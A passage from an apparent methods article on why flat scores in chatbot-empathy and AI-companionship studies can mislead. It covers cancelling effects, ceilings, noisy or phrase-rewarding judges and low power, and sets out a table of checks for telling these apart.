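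Broad and narrow measures also gave different results in a study of real chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but did not significantly predict later scores on a broader, more stable measure of social connection. The broader measure may have diluted a real change. If the answer to one question out of ten changes by a whole point and the others stay the same, the average changes by only 0.1. Or the single question may have been noisy and the link a fluke. Results for each item of the broader scale would help to separate these explanations.

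Effects can cancel across people too. A gentle opening might comfort one nurse on a night shift and upset another who is trying to stay composed. If half the nurses gain 5 points of mood and half lose 5, the average effect is zero, but the spread of scores would still grow. If a nurse's response doesn't depend on her starting mood, the standard deviation would rise from 10 without the chatbot to √(100 + 25), or about 11.2, with it.

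### How to read a flat score

The most useful check is whether the score moves when the tester knows it should. The tester can mix two extra sets of replies in with the model's ordinary ones without telling the judge. One set comes from the same model, instructed to be curt. A skilled counsellor has improved the replies in the other set, and people who have had similar problems have confirmed that the changes help. A useful score should be lower for the curt replies and higher for the improved ones.

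The other checks depend on which explanation the tester wants to rule out:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause | Result that fits no real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Add the counsellor's improved replies, and count how many scores are at or near the maximum | Curt replies score lower, but improved replies score no higher | Both sets move as expected, and the original models still score alike |
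| Random error | Score the same replies again, or have several raters score them | Scores change a lot between attempts | Scores barely change, and the models still score alike |
| A judge that rewards stock phrases | Pair each reply with another user's message | Mismatched replies keep their scores | Mismatched replies lose points, and the models still score alike |
| Low power | Compare the confidence interval with a margin chosen in advance | The interval extends beyond the margin | The whole interval lies within the margin |
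| Cancelling parts | Report every part of a composite separately | Some parts rise and others fall | Every part stays within its own margin |
| Cancelling people | Compare the spread of outcomes between groups, and test subgroups chosen in advance | The spread grows, or subgroups move in opposite directions | The spread and the subgroups stay the same |

The tester should establish that the score can move before checking how precisely it stayed flat. If a judge gives every reply a 9, a narrow interval around its average is not evidence that empathy stayed the same. Similarly, the tester should check whether a questionnaire has a ceiling before recruiting 1,600 people per group.

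Some of these checks are possible with Keeman and Keeman's published figures. The confidence interval passes by half a point, and their table lists the parts of the total separately. Their figures can't rule out a ceiling or a judge that rewards stock phrases. They plan to compare the judge's scores with those of clinical psychologists, which should show whether the judge scores too generously. The comparison will only test for a ceiling if the psychologists also score some replies that are clearly better than anything the three models wrote.
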